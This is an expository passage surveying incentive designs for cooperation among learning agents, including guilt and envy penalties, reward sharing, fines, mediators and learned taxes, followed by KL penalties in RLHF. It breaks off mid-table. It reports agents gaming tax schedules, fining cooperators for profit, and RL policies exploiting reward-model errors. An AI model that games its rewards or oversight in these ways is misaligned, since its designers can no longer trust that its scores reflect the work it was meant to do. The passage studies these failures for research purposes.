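Hughes and colleagues avoided having to define defection by penalising differences in reward, which a training program can measure directly. They adapted a model of human fairness that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. At each step, agent i receives

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward at that step, N is the number of agents, and both sums run over all the other agents j. The quantity eᵢ is a running total of agent i's rewards in which older rewards count for less. Agents pick apples at different moments, so without this running total each apple would create a gap in reward that vanished one step later.

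The first penalty is for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The second is for having more, which they compare to guilt. They tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. The leader is 8 ahead of everyone else, so its guilt penalty is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points a step. Each of the others is 8 behind one agent and level with the rest, so its envy penalty is 5 × 8/4 = 10 points a step.

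The guilt penalty on each step is small compared with the reward of 1 for an apple, but it recurs on every step that the agent stays ahead. If running totals shrink by 5% a step, an apple adds 1 to the agent's total at first, then 0.95, then about 0.90, and so on, for a sum of 20. If the agent stays ahead of all the others, the extra guilt from one apple is 0.05 × 20 = 1 before discounting, which cancels the reward for eating it.

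Agents without either penalty failed to reach good outcomes in both games. The two penalties helped in different places:

| Game | Guilt penalty | Envy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Much higher collective return, with two of the five agents doing a lot of cleaning | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even if only one agent in five has the penalty |

Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt works in Cleanup because cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce it. Cleaning makes more apples grow, the other agents eat them, and the gap in rewards closes. Guilt is a noisier signal in Harvest, where it depends on the changing arrangement of apples and the agent has to learn to hold back.

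Envy works in Harvest because agents in these experiments could also fine each other. Each fine took 1 unit of reward from the agent imposing it and 50 from its target. An envious agent can reduce its own penalty by fining agents that have earned more, which teaches the others not to overharvest. The fines destroyed a large amount of reward, and Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as grossly inefficient.

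The benefits of both penalties disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed them, so the penalties seem to help partly by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later. Guilt also had to be widespread in the group, because agents without it can exploit those that have it.

### When nobody earns anything

Both inequality penalties depend only on differences between agents. If nobody has earned anything, every running total is 0, so every term in the two sums is max(0 − 0, 0) = 0 and neither penalty applies. In Cleanup, this happens when nobody cleans the river, so the worst outcome in the game incurs no penalty. This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result.

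The envy penalty also makes that outcome harder to leave. An agent that starts cleaning while the others wait in the field falls behind them in reward as soon as apples appear, and the penalty then reduces its reward further.

The same weakness appears in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a cooperator, an agent with a guilt weight β earns 5 − 5β by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if β is above 0.4. Against a defector, it earns 0 − 5α by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so no choice of α and β makes cooperation the better reply. Even a strong guilt penalty therefore leaves mutual defection stable alongside mutual cooperation, whereas a fine above 2 eliminates mutual defection.

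*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder version of this problem. Pairs of agents were trained in a harder form of Cleanup, where the cleaning tool failed half the time. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, selfish pairs scored 0.34 and inequity-averse pairs 0.60. But the inequity-averse pairs cleaned no more than the selfish ones, and their combined reward was only slightly higher, at 0.14 per step compared with 0.12. The free rider had reduced the inequality mainly by leaving some apples for its partner. This partly bypasses the penalty, because it narrows the reward gap without making the river cleaner.

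In one of the ten inequity-averse runs, neither agent cleaned 50 or more times in an episode, which did not happen with any other method. That run may still have produced some apples, so it does not confirm the inference about zero reward.

In Harvest, selfish pairs stripped the apples from the map while earning almost equal rewards, with an equality score of 0.99, so there was very little inequality to penalize. Inequity-averse pairs collected less than selfish ones, 0.43 versus 0.49 per step, although each figure comes from a single training run.

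Guo and colleagues tested a related penalty on each agent for departing from a target balance between its own reward and the average reward of the others. In Cleanup, the group's return was 51 when the target was equality and 1,411 when the target was altruistic, meaning that all the reward should go to others. In open Harvest, the returns were 68 with the equality target and 255 with the altruistic one. Equality worked well only in some of the simpler games, such as Coins, where two agents collect coins of two colours and taking the other's colour makes the other agent lose points. The returns in Coins were 160 with the equality target and 162 with the altruistic one.

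The comparison favours altruism because Guo and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight for the altruistic target and reused it for the other targets. In Harvest, agents with the altruistic target sometimes left apples unpicked so that others could have them. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation there by the number of apples left on the map, so these agents score highly on cooperation while the group collects less.

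### How much reward agents need to share

A designer can also give each agent a share of what the others earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate the smallest share that makes cooperation each agent's best choice whatever the others do. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that it ends up with

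s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the others

The same quantity can be written as a penalty:

own reward − (1 − s) × (own reward − average reward of the others)

In this form it resembles the guilt term, with a weight of 1 − s on being ahead. But when the agent is behind, it becomes a bonus, whereas inequity aversion would impose an envy penalty. An agent can therefore gain by helping others even if they end up with more than it has.

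In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the calculation has two parts:

- Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 5s, so cooperation is better if s is below 3/5.
- Against a defector, cooperating gives 5(1 − s) and defecting gives 1, so cooperation is better if s is below 4/5.

Each player must therefore give away more than 40% of its reward. If each gives away only 30%, defecting against a cooperator earns 3.5 and cooperating with a defector earns 1.5, so the game is again a snowdrift game, as it was with a fine of 1.5.

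Willis and colleagues use a game in which defecting gains a player 1 point and cooperating gives 3 points to the other. Players can keep up to 75% of their rewards in this game. With more players, the 3 points are divided equally among all the others, and the largest fraction each can keep is

3/(3 + (n − 1))

where n is the number of players. That is 60% for three players, 43% for five and 25% for ten. The benefit of cooperating is spread over more players as the group grows, so each needs a larger stake in the others' rewards to take account of it. A flat fine on defection does not have this problem here. Defecting always gains 1 point, so any fine above 1 is enough for a group of any size, provided the program can recognise a defection.

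Reward sharing can also work in large groups if the designer knows who affects whom. In one version of the game, each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. In a group of any size, each player can then keep 75% of its reward and give the other 25% to the player whose cooperation it depends on. Equal sharing would send most transfers to players who don't affect the giver.

### Measured sharing thresholds

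These calculations need a complete table of payoffs, which nobody can write down for a game like Harvest. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), Willis and colleagues therefore estimate the threshold by training agents. They first train the agents to be selfish, then increase the amount of sharing in stages until the group does about as well as it can. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding, because the agents have to unlearn selfish habits.

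Group size had a large effect before agents shared any rewards. In the paper's version of Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents maintained good outcomes in all five training runs. Groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples, and none grew back. Each agent keeps the whole benefit of an apple it picks, but in a larger group it bears a smaller part of the later loss.

The threshold can also be sharp. In one game with seven agents, the average return was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%.

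Guo and colleagues measured thresholds across a wider set of games. They describe the amount of sharing as a ratio of how much an agent gains when another agent receives a point to how much it gains when it receives the point itself. A ratio of 0 means the agent is selfish, and a ratio of 1 means all rewards count equally. The prisoner's dilemma above needs a ratio of more than two thirds. The last column gives the smallest ratio that achieved at least 95% of the best return.

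| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Smallest sufficient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Harvest in two closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 |
| Open Harvest | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 |

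In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or work together for more valuable gold, and a little reward sharing is enough for them to cooperate. In Gift Refinement, a token becomes more valuable when an agent gives it away, and the agents need to value each other's rewards fully. In Open Harvest, a small amount of sharing barely helps, with a return of 70 at a ratio of 0.25, compared with 67 for selfish agents.

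More sharing sometimes reduced what agents earned. In Cleanup, they earned an average of 1,780 at a ratio of 0.5 but 970 when they counted all rewards equally. Guo and colleagues suggest that full sharing makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions produced a reward, and lets it benefit from others' work while doing none. Results in Cleanup varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 340 at the best ratio, but the gap between the two averages is more than twice that.

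These thresholds are approximate because Guo and colleagues tested only five ratios. In Coins, the true threshold could be anywhere above 0.25 and up to 0.5. The thresholds also depend on each game's layout. Dividing Harvest into rooms made it easier to sustain the apples, since a defector that emptied one room had to find its way to the other.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Sharing can leave agents with very unequal rewards, and a penalty on inequality can leave them equally poor. Wei and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by training each agent on a single formula. For two agents it is

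(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number a is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ controls how strongly the formula favours equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is the same as reward sharing, and lower values of ρ reduce the score for an unequal split.

Wei and colleagues used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup, so an agent scores 1 if both agents earn 1 point, about 0.17 if only the other agent earns one, and about 0.002 if it alone earns one. When neither agent is earning anything, an agent can therefore still raise its score by helping its partner. Under inequity aversion with α = 5, the same help would lower its score by 5 points. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to expected future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues compared rewards that agents had already received.

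They compared four kinds of agent in the harder version of Cleanup, with ten training runs for each:

| Agents | Combined reward per step | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Trained on average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

When agents were trained on the average reward, one did all the cleaning and the other ate almost everything. In the combined version, both usually cleaned, and each unit of cleaning produced more reward. When the cleaning tool always worked, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs, compared with three for inequity aversion.

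Wei and colleagues then varied the two settings separately in Cleanup. Giving more weight to the partner's reward increased cleaning. A stronger preference for equality divided the cleaning more evenly without increasing it. If the weight on an agent's own reward was too low, both rewards and work became very unequal.

In Harvest, the combined agents collected 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents trained on the average reward and 0.49 for selfish agents. Each method had only one training run, so the evidence is weaker than for Cleanup.

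Both comparisons used two agents, and the dilemma is usually harder for larger groups. When Wei and colleagues tested groups of five in Harvest with the same weight on an agent's own reward, returns still fell during training. Changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and an extreme value of −10 helped but did not stop the decline. Wei and colleagues had chosen both settings by searching for values that worked in each game, so a designer with a new environment would have to repeat the search.

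### Taking the weight from human guilt

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, propose measuring the penalty weight in people instead of searching for it. They used existing data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payoff and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their happiness. A partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness more when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. Mehta and Shah estimated this difference at 1.118 and used it as the penalty weight.

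They then trained two agents on a similar task. The agents take turns choosing for both of them, and if one chooses the lottery, each draws its own result. If the partner receives less than the lottery's expected value, the agent that chose the lottery receives a penalty equal to the weight times the shortfall.

| Condition | Weight | Safe choices | Total return | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
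| No guilt | 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 | 2.55 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 | 2.20 |
| Full shortfall penalty | 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 | 1.78 |
| Weight from human data | 1.118 | 45.9% | 18.4 | 1.55 |
| Human participants | – | 48.4% | – | – |

The fixed penalty is not a flat fine. It charges half of the same shortfall, so all four conditions differ only in the weight.

The task's payoffs may explain why a low weight has little effect. A losing draw happens half the time and typically falls about 15 points short of the expected value, so the lottery's expected penalty is about 7.5 points times the weight. At a weight of 0.5, the agent should still choose the lottery if its expected value is about 4 points higher than the safe payoff. At a weight of 1.118, the difference has to be more than 8 points.

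Agents with the human weight came closest to the human rate of safe choices. Mehta and Shah conclude that the match depends on a scale taken from human data, not simply on a larger weight. Their results do not support that distinction, because safe choices and closeness to the human rate both rose with every increase in the weight. A weight slightly above 1.118 might have matched the human rate even better.

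The human estimate is also very uncertain. With a standard error of 7.39, the data are compatible with a weight of zero, a negative weight or one several times larger. The estimate is in points of happiness per bad outcome, while the agents' penalty multiplies a shortfall in payoff, so the units do not match. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption. They trained each condition only once.

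Choosing the lottery also differs from defecting in Cleanup or Harvest. Both agents draw from the same lottery, so a choice that raises one agent's expected payoff raises its partner's by the same amount. The penalty protects the partner from bad luck, and the agents with no guilt had the highest total return.

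## Fines, taxes and transfers between learning agents

Designers can also let agents fine one another during play, or train a planner to tax them. The agent or planner that imposes the penalty then responds to incentives too. Agents have no reason to fine others when doing so lowers their own reward on net, and they may fine agents that have done nothing wrong when it raises their reward.

### Who pays for the punishment

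An agent that fires the fining beam in Cleanup or Harvest loses 1 point, and the agent it hits loses 50. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports that groups of five ordinary agents with the beam earned a collective reward of only 89 in Cleanup, even though a fine that large should outweigh almost anything an agent could gain by free riding. Inequity-averse groups earned 275, and groups whose agents received a bonus for influencing other agents' actions earned up to 392.

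An agent that has the beam may still have no reason to use it. Suppose one agent strips a patch of apples, so that each of the other four loses 0.5 points, and a single fine would prevent this. The fine would save the four 2 points in total, but the agent that fires would lose 1 point and save only 0.5, so none of them fires. If the harm to each is 3 points, any one of them would gain by firing alone, but each does better still if another agent fires. Punishment is therefore itself a social dilemma, which researchers call the second-order dilemma.

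Learning probably makes the problem worse. The target may need many fines before its behaviour changes, and the punisher loses reward each time it issues one, long before it sees any benefit. The envy penalty that Hughes and colleagues used gives agents a more immediate motive to fine others.

### Punishing by formula

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, use a formula to decide when an agent punishes, so the agent cannot learn to leave punishment to others. Each agent first trains a network to find which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. The network gives each possible action a probability, which is higher for more harmful actions. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than one divided by the number of possible actions.

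The fine rises with that probability, so worse defections draw larger fines. In a game where agents could contribute up to 1 point to a common pot, contributing nothing drew the full fine, contributing 0.1 drew 79% of it and contributing 0.2 drew 70%. Each agent also checks at intervals whether its fines have reduced the other's defections. If they did not in four of ten periods, the agent's chance of punishing the next defection falls to 60%.

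The simplest test was a repeated public goods game. Five agents each keep 1 point or put it in a pot, and the program triples the pot and shares it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If the other four each fine a defector, contributing is the better choice once each fine exceeds 0.1. Trained agents needed slightly larger fines. They all contributed when the fine was at least 0.3, even if the punisher lost 1.4 points by imposing it. With a fine of 0.2, they all contributed only if the punisher lost 0.4 or less.

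The cost of punishing drops out of this calculation because an agent incurs it whether or not it contributes. Not punishing would avoid that cost, but the formula does not allow it. The second-order dilemma therefore remains for anyone who can remove the formula. Tang and colleagues set the fine at 0.7 in this game, so three punishers would take 2.1 points from a defector, still far more than the 0.4 it gains. An owner who switched off punishment in one agent would avoid the cost of punishing while the others were still learning to cooperate, and would lose almost no deterrence. A designer who controls every agent can prevent this.

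Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four grid games. The table gives the group's reward from the game itself, leaving out fines and the cost of imposing them.

| Game | Full method | With an untrained defection network | Punishing every defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift (clearing snow for everyone) | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt (hunting together or alone) | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
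| Foraging (some berries damage the supply) | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

No other method tested did well in all four games. Ordinary learners that could choose to punish mostly kept defecting. The results depended heavily on identifying defection correctly, but changing the chance of punishment made almost no difference. When every agent used the method, they soon stopped defecting, so punishment was rarely needed.

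The adjustment matters more against an opponent that never changes. The punisher gradually gave up punishing an agent that always defected. This saves the punisher points, but it also shrinks the expected fine for a defector that holds out long enough. Opponents trained with PPO, a standard method, moved towards cooperation instead of holding out, though a more patient learner might not.

The designer still has to know roughly what defection is worth. Tang and colleagues chose each game's fine to offset the gain from defecting. In Coins, for example, taking the other agent's coin earns 1 point and the fine is 1.1. They did not test Cleanup or Harvest, where defection is harder to recognise. In Harvest, every apple one agent picks is unavailable to the others, so a network trained to detect harm to its owner might count ordinary picking as defection.

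### Paying the fine to the punisher

A more direct way to address the second-order dilemma is to give the fine to the agent that imposes it. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, by Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, pairs agents at random at each step. Each agent chooses an action and may also name an action to penalise. If its partner takes the named action, the program transfers the fine from the partner to the agent that named the action.

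The experiments used groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a game where the program doubles all contributions and shares them equally. Cooperation was low and unstable without fines but rose above 90% at all three group sizes when fines were added, and larger fines increased it further. In a 16-agent version, agents that could fine others ended up earning more than those that could not, regardless of how many there were of each, so paying punishers does give them a reason to punish.

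It also gives them a reason to fine cooperators. By the end of training with 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 agents cooperated and penalised defection, about ten cooperated but penalised cooperation, and four defected and penalised cooperation. Since about 60 of the 64 agents cooperated, an agent that penalised cooperation collected the fine from roughly 94% of its partners. That earned it about 150 points a step, about 15 times the 10 or so points earned by an agent that penalised defection.

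Schmid and colleagues' two-player prisoner's dilemma shows how this incentive can affect cooperation. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get 0. A lone defector gets 1.5, and its partner loses 0.5. The fine is 2 points. The table starts from the outcome the designer wants, and each row changes one agent's choice to its best reply.

| What changes | Agent A | Agent B | A's reward | B's reward |
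|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Cooperates, fines defection | Cooperates, fines defection | 1 | 1 |
| A | Cooperates, fines cooperation | Cooperates, fines defection | 3 | −1 |
| B | Cooperates, fines cooperation | Defects, fines cooperation | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| A | Defects, fines defection | Defects, fines cooperation | 2 | −2 |
| B | Defects, fines defection | Cooperates, fines defection | −0.5 | 1.5 |

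A's best reply to the last row is to cooperate and fine cooperation, which leads back to the second row. Mutual cooperation is therefore not stable under this rule. Schmid and colleagues found similar cycles and no stable equilibrium in their own analysis. They suggest that training settled on cooperation because agents explored less over time. If so, agents that kept exploring might stop cooperating.

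The needless fines would not show up in the usual measures of success. A transfer only moves reward from one agent to another, so the group's total reward stays the same, and the cooperation rate does not include whom agents fine.

Tang and colleagues' comparison included two methods that reward agents for punishing others. One rewards agents for enforcing a group norm. In Coins, both agents came to punish every action, and neither learned to collect coins. Agents using the other method, from Schmid and colleagues, earned less than ordinary independent learners in the snowdrift, stag hunt and foraging games. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the reward for punishing, which they say distracted agents from the game. The high cooperation rates in Schmid and colleagues' experiments may therefore depend on very simple games, where each agent has two actions and can always tell from a fine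 which one is right.

### A mediator that punishes

Agents can also leave punishment to a mediator, a program that acts for any agent that delegates its decisions. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Cleanup with two agents. On the first step, each agent decides whether to delegate for the whole episode. If both do, the mediator follows a policy trained to maximise their combined reward. If only one does, a punishing mediator controls that agent with a policy trained to minimise the other's reward.

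The agents never learned to delegate, although in theory this threat should persuade both to do so. Once both have delegated, neither gains by leaving, because the mediator would use the other agent to punish it. But an agent that tried delegating usually did so when its partner had not, so it spent the episode punishing the partner, and both earned little. If a partner delegates in one episode out of ten, nine out of ten attempts end this way. Average reward stayed close to what agents earned without a mediator, but the worse-off agent earned much less.

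The problem gets worse with more agents, because this mediator stops punishing only when every agent delegates. If ten agents each independently delegate 90% of the time, all ten delegate in only about 35% of episodes. McAleer and colleagues found that, in randomly generated games, the punishing mediator did worse as the number of agents or actions increased.

Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, removes the punishment. If only one agent in Cleanup delegates, both play as they would have anyway. An agent therefore risks nothing by delegating alone and gains if its partner delegates too. The agents learned to delegate every time, and both the average reward and the worse-off agent's reward were much higher than with the punishing mediator. But the guarantee that delegating is never worse than not delegating holds only for two agents.

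### Taxing harm to others

A planner that can tax agents does not need them to volunteer. An externality is an effect on others that does not show up in the payoff of whoever caused it. A Pigovian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges for harmful externalities.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 points, and the other agent loses 3. A tax equal to the harm leaves the defector with 2 points, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. An agent that defects against a defector gains 1 point, and the other loses 4, so the tax deters that too. Unlike a flat fine, this tax adjusts to the harm. It deters an action whenever the harm to others exceeds the agent's gain, which is exactly when the action lowers the group's total payoff.

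Nobody can write down the harm from each action in Cleanup, so Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, train a planner to find suitable taxes. The planner observes the environment and what every agent does. At each step it chooses a tax rate for each agent and a share of the proceeds for each agent, which they call an allowance. An agent then receives

own reward × (1 − tax rate) + allowance share × total tax collected

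The agents learn to maximise this amount, while the planner learns to maximise their total reward from the game. Training also penalises the planner if taxes and allowances don't balance. In the experiments, the planner could save tax in a bank and spend it later, which matters in Cleanup because cleaning comes before the apples that are taxed to reward it.

Hua and colleagues argue that a planner that maximises total reward will approximate the ideal Pigovian tax. Their proof leaves out how agents influence one another, a large omission in a social dilemma. Their printed formula for the ideal tax also wrongly adds the charge to the agent's reward, although the proof subtracts it. A second error is that the formula bases the charge on the fall in the whole group's reward, which includes the defector's own gain. In the example above, the total falls from 6 to 5, so the charge would be 1, and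 the defector would keep 4 points and still do better than by cooperating. These errors do not affect the trained planner directly, because it learns its rates from total reward without using the formula.

In a small game called Escape Room, for example, one agent must pull a lever and lose 1 point so that another can open a door and earn 10. Selfish agents wait for someone else to pull the lever. The trained planner taxes the agent that opens the door and rewards the one that pulls the lever, and the agents then finish in a single step.

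In Cleanup with two agents, LOPT came close to the best possible total on both a small and a larger map, while several other methods did so only on the small one. On the larger map, inequity-averse agents did much worse than ordinary learners. With five agents on a bigger map, where apples grew back slowly, LOPT outperformed an ordinary learner and two methods that reward agents for social influence or curiosity. Hua and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

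In one recorded episode with five agents, one agent cleaned the river full time, two both cleaned and picked apples, and two only picked apples. The two pickers paid heavy taxes, the full-time cleaner received large allowances, and the two that did both received allowances while cleaning and paid tax while picking. Nobody had to define defection or assign roles in advance.

Because the tax is a percentage of the agent's own reward, the planner cannot tax an agent on a step where it earns nothing, however much harm it does. For example, an idle agent in Cleanup neither cleans nor eats, so the planner can only offer it an allowance for cleaning. An agent could also avoid tax by doing harm at one time and earning its reward at another. Hua and colleagues do not report any agents doing this, but agents in another study did learn to game their taxes.

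### Gaming a tax schedule

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained agents to earn income in a simulated economy while a planner learned to set their taxes. The abstract reports that the agents learned "tax-gaming strategies" but does not describe them. One possible strategy is to vary income from one period to the next, which saves tax under some tax schedules but not others.

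Suppose an agent can earn 50 points in each of two periods, or nothing in the first and 100 in the second.

| Tax schedule | Tax on 50 + 50 | Tax on 0 + 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on the first 50 points, 10% above that | 40 | 25 |
| 10% on the first 50 points, 40% above that | 10 | 25 |

The agent saves 15 points in tax by earning everything at once under the first schedule or by spreading its income evenly under the second. Its total income is the same in all four cases, so it can pay less tax without doing anything the planner wanted, much as a single agent bypasses a penalty.

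Zheng and colleagues report that, despite the gaming, the learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the other tax policies, including the Saez tax, a prominent framework from economics. The learned policy had a higher top rate and larger subsidies for low incomes. In experiments with people, it only roughly matched the Saez tax on this trade-off.

A later paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), measured the product of equality and productivity in several simulated economies. In one layout, the planner's taxes beat the Saez tax by over 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten.

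The planner's objective may explain why it succeeded despite gaming. It learned to improve equality and productivity, so a strategy that reduced either one also reduced the planner's score, and the planner could change the tax schedule in response. A planner rewarded for the amount of tax collected would have had no such reason to protect the rest of the economy. But these simulations measure equality and productivity exactly. If agents could hide income from the planner, its objective would also be open to gaming. The tax redistributes income rather than charging for harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a planner can detect hidden damage.

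### Sanctions between language models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let language models punish or reward one another in a public goods game. In their framework, SanctSim, seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and joins one of two groups, only one of which allows sanctions. Each group's contributions grow by 60%, and its members share them equally. Members of the sanctioning group can then spend a token to give another member one token or take three away from them.

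If all seven join the sanctioning group, a member gets back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. If each of the other six spends one token to punish a free rider, the free rider loses 18, more than it gained. But each of the six does better by keeping its token and leaving the punishment to the others, as with the fining beam.

The table shows averages for each model and for people in the earlier experiment the game was based on. Each agent gets 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and nobody uses sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributes.

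| Players | Contribution out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
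| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and the two o1 models were free riders more than half the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily bring better cooperation. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Within o3-mini, more reasoning went with higher contributions but lower payoffs. The high-reasoning setting had the highest ratio of punishment to reward and earned less than a group in which nobody contributed. Punishment may explain part of this, because each punishing token destroys four tokens in total.

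Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. GPT-4o had the highest payoff of any model and hardly punished at all, so the threat of fines is unlikely to explain its cooperation.

These agents responded to prompts without being trained on the game's payoffs or penalties. The prompts described the rules and the agents' history but gave them no goal, so a model that contributed might have been following habits from its earlier training. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found signs of this in Qwen 2.5 models of various sizes. People's contributions to a public good usually fall over ten rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose, and the models did not defect even when the prompt identified the last round. Agents trained to maximise their tokens could respond very differently to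 the same sanctions.

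## Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually cannot list every bad answer in advance, so many penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the version from before this stage of training. They usually use a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

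### The formula and the policy it implies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty for moving away from a reference model is meant to keep the language model's text similar to the text the reward model learned from, because the reward model's errors should be small on such text.

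*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the quantity to maximise as

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. π(y) is the probability that the model being trained produces y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β is the penalty weight. In practice, the training program computes a penalty for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.2, the penalty is β × log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39β. The penalty is negative when the model gives a token a lower probability than the reference does, but its average over the model's output distribution is never negative.

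*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective. Shifting a little probability towards an output y gains r(y), its reward, and costs β × (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1). At the best policy the net gain must be equal for all outputs, or the model could do better by moving probability from one to another. Solving for π(y) gives

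best π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence.

Suppose the reference model produces a certain nonsensical output once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model wrongly gives that output a reward of 10 and every other output 0.

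| β | exp(10/β) | Final probability of the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 485 million | Over 99.99% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.07% |

Producing the bad output every time would receive a reward of 10 and a penalty of β × log(10,000), or about 9.2β. The reward exceeds the penalty at β = 1 but not at β = 2. The right β therefore depends on the size of the reward model's errors. If the mistaken reward were 20, the bad output would have a probability of 69% at β = 2.

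The penalty also applies to good and bad changes alike. If the rare output were an excellent answer that deserved its 10 points, β = 2 would still limit its probability to 1.5%.

The penalty for a bad output also depends on how low a probability the reference model gives it. A reference model that imitates people may give a small probability to things they would never do, because it is uncertain about their behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an optimiser can exploit this. It proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives very little probability to anything the people it imitates might never do, and proves that this reference can restrain a model at least as strongly as the people's own policy would. However, every available policy may be far from such a cautious reference, so the system may have to keep asking people for help.

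### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In the example above, a large enough β keeps the bad output rare. Kwa and colleagues prove that no β is large enough if the reward has a heavy tail. A tail is heavy if the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For example, 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, while e^(−t) is light-tailed.

The proof builds a policy that usually behaves like the reference model but, with probability c/t, produces an output with a reward above t, where c can be any chosen number. These outputs add at least about c to the average reward, since c/t times t is c. The table shows the resulting KL divergence for c = 10.

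| t | Probability of a reward above t under the new policy | KL with a 1/t³ tail | KL with an e^(−t) tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
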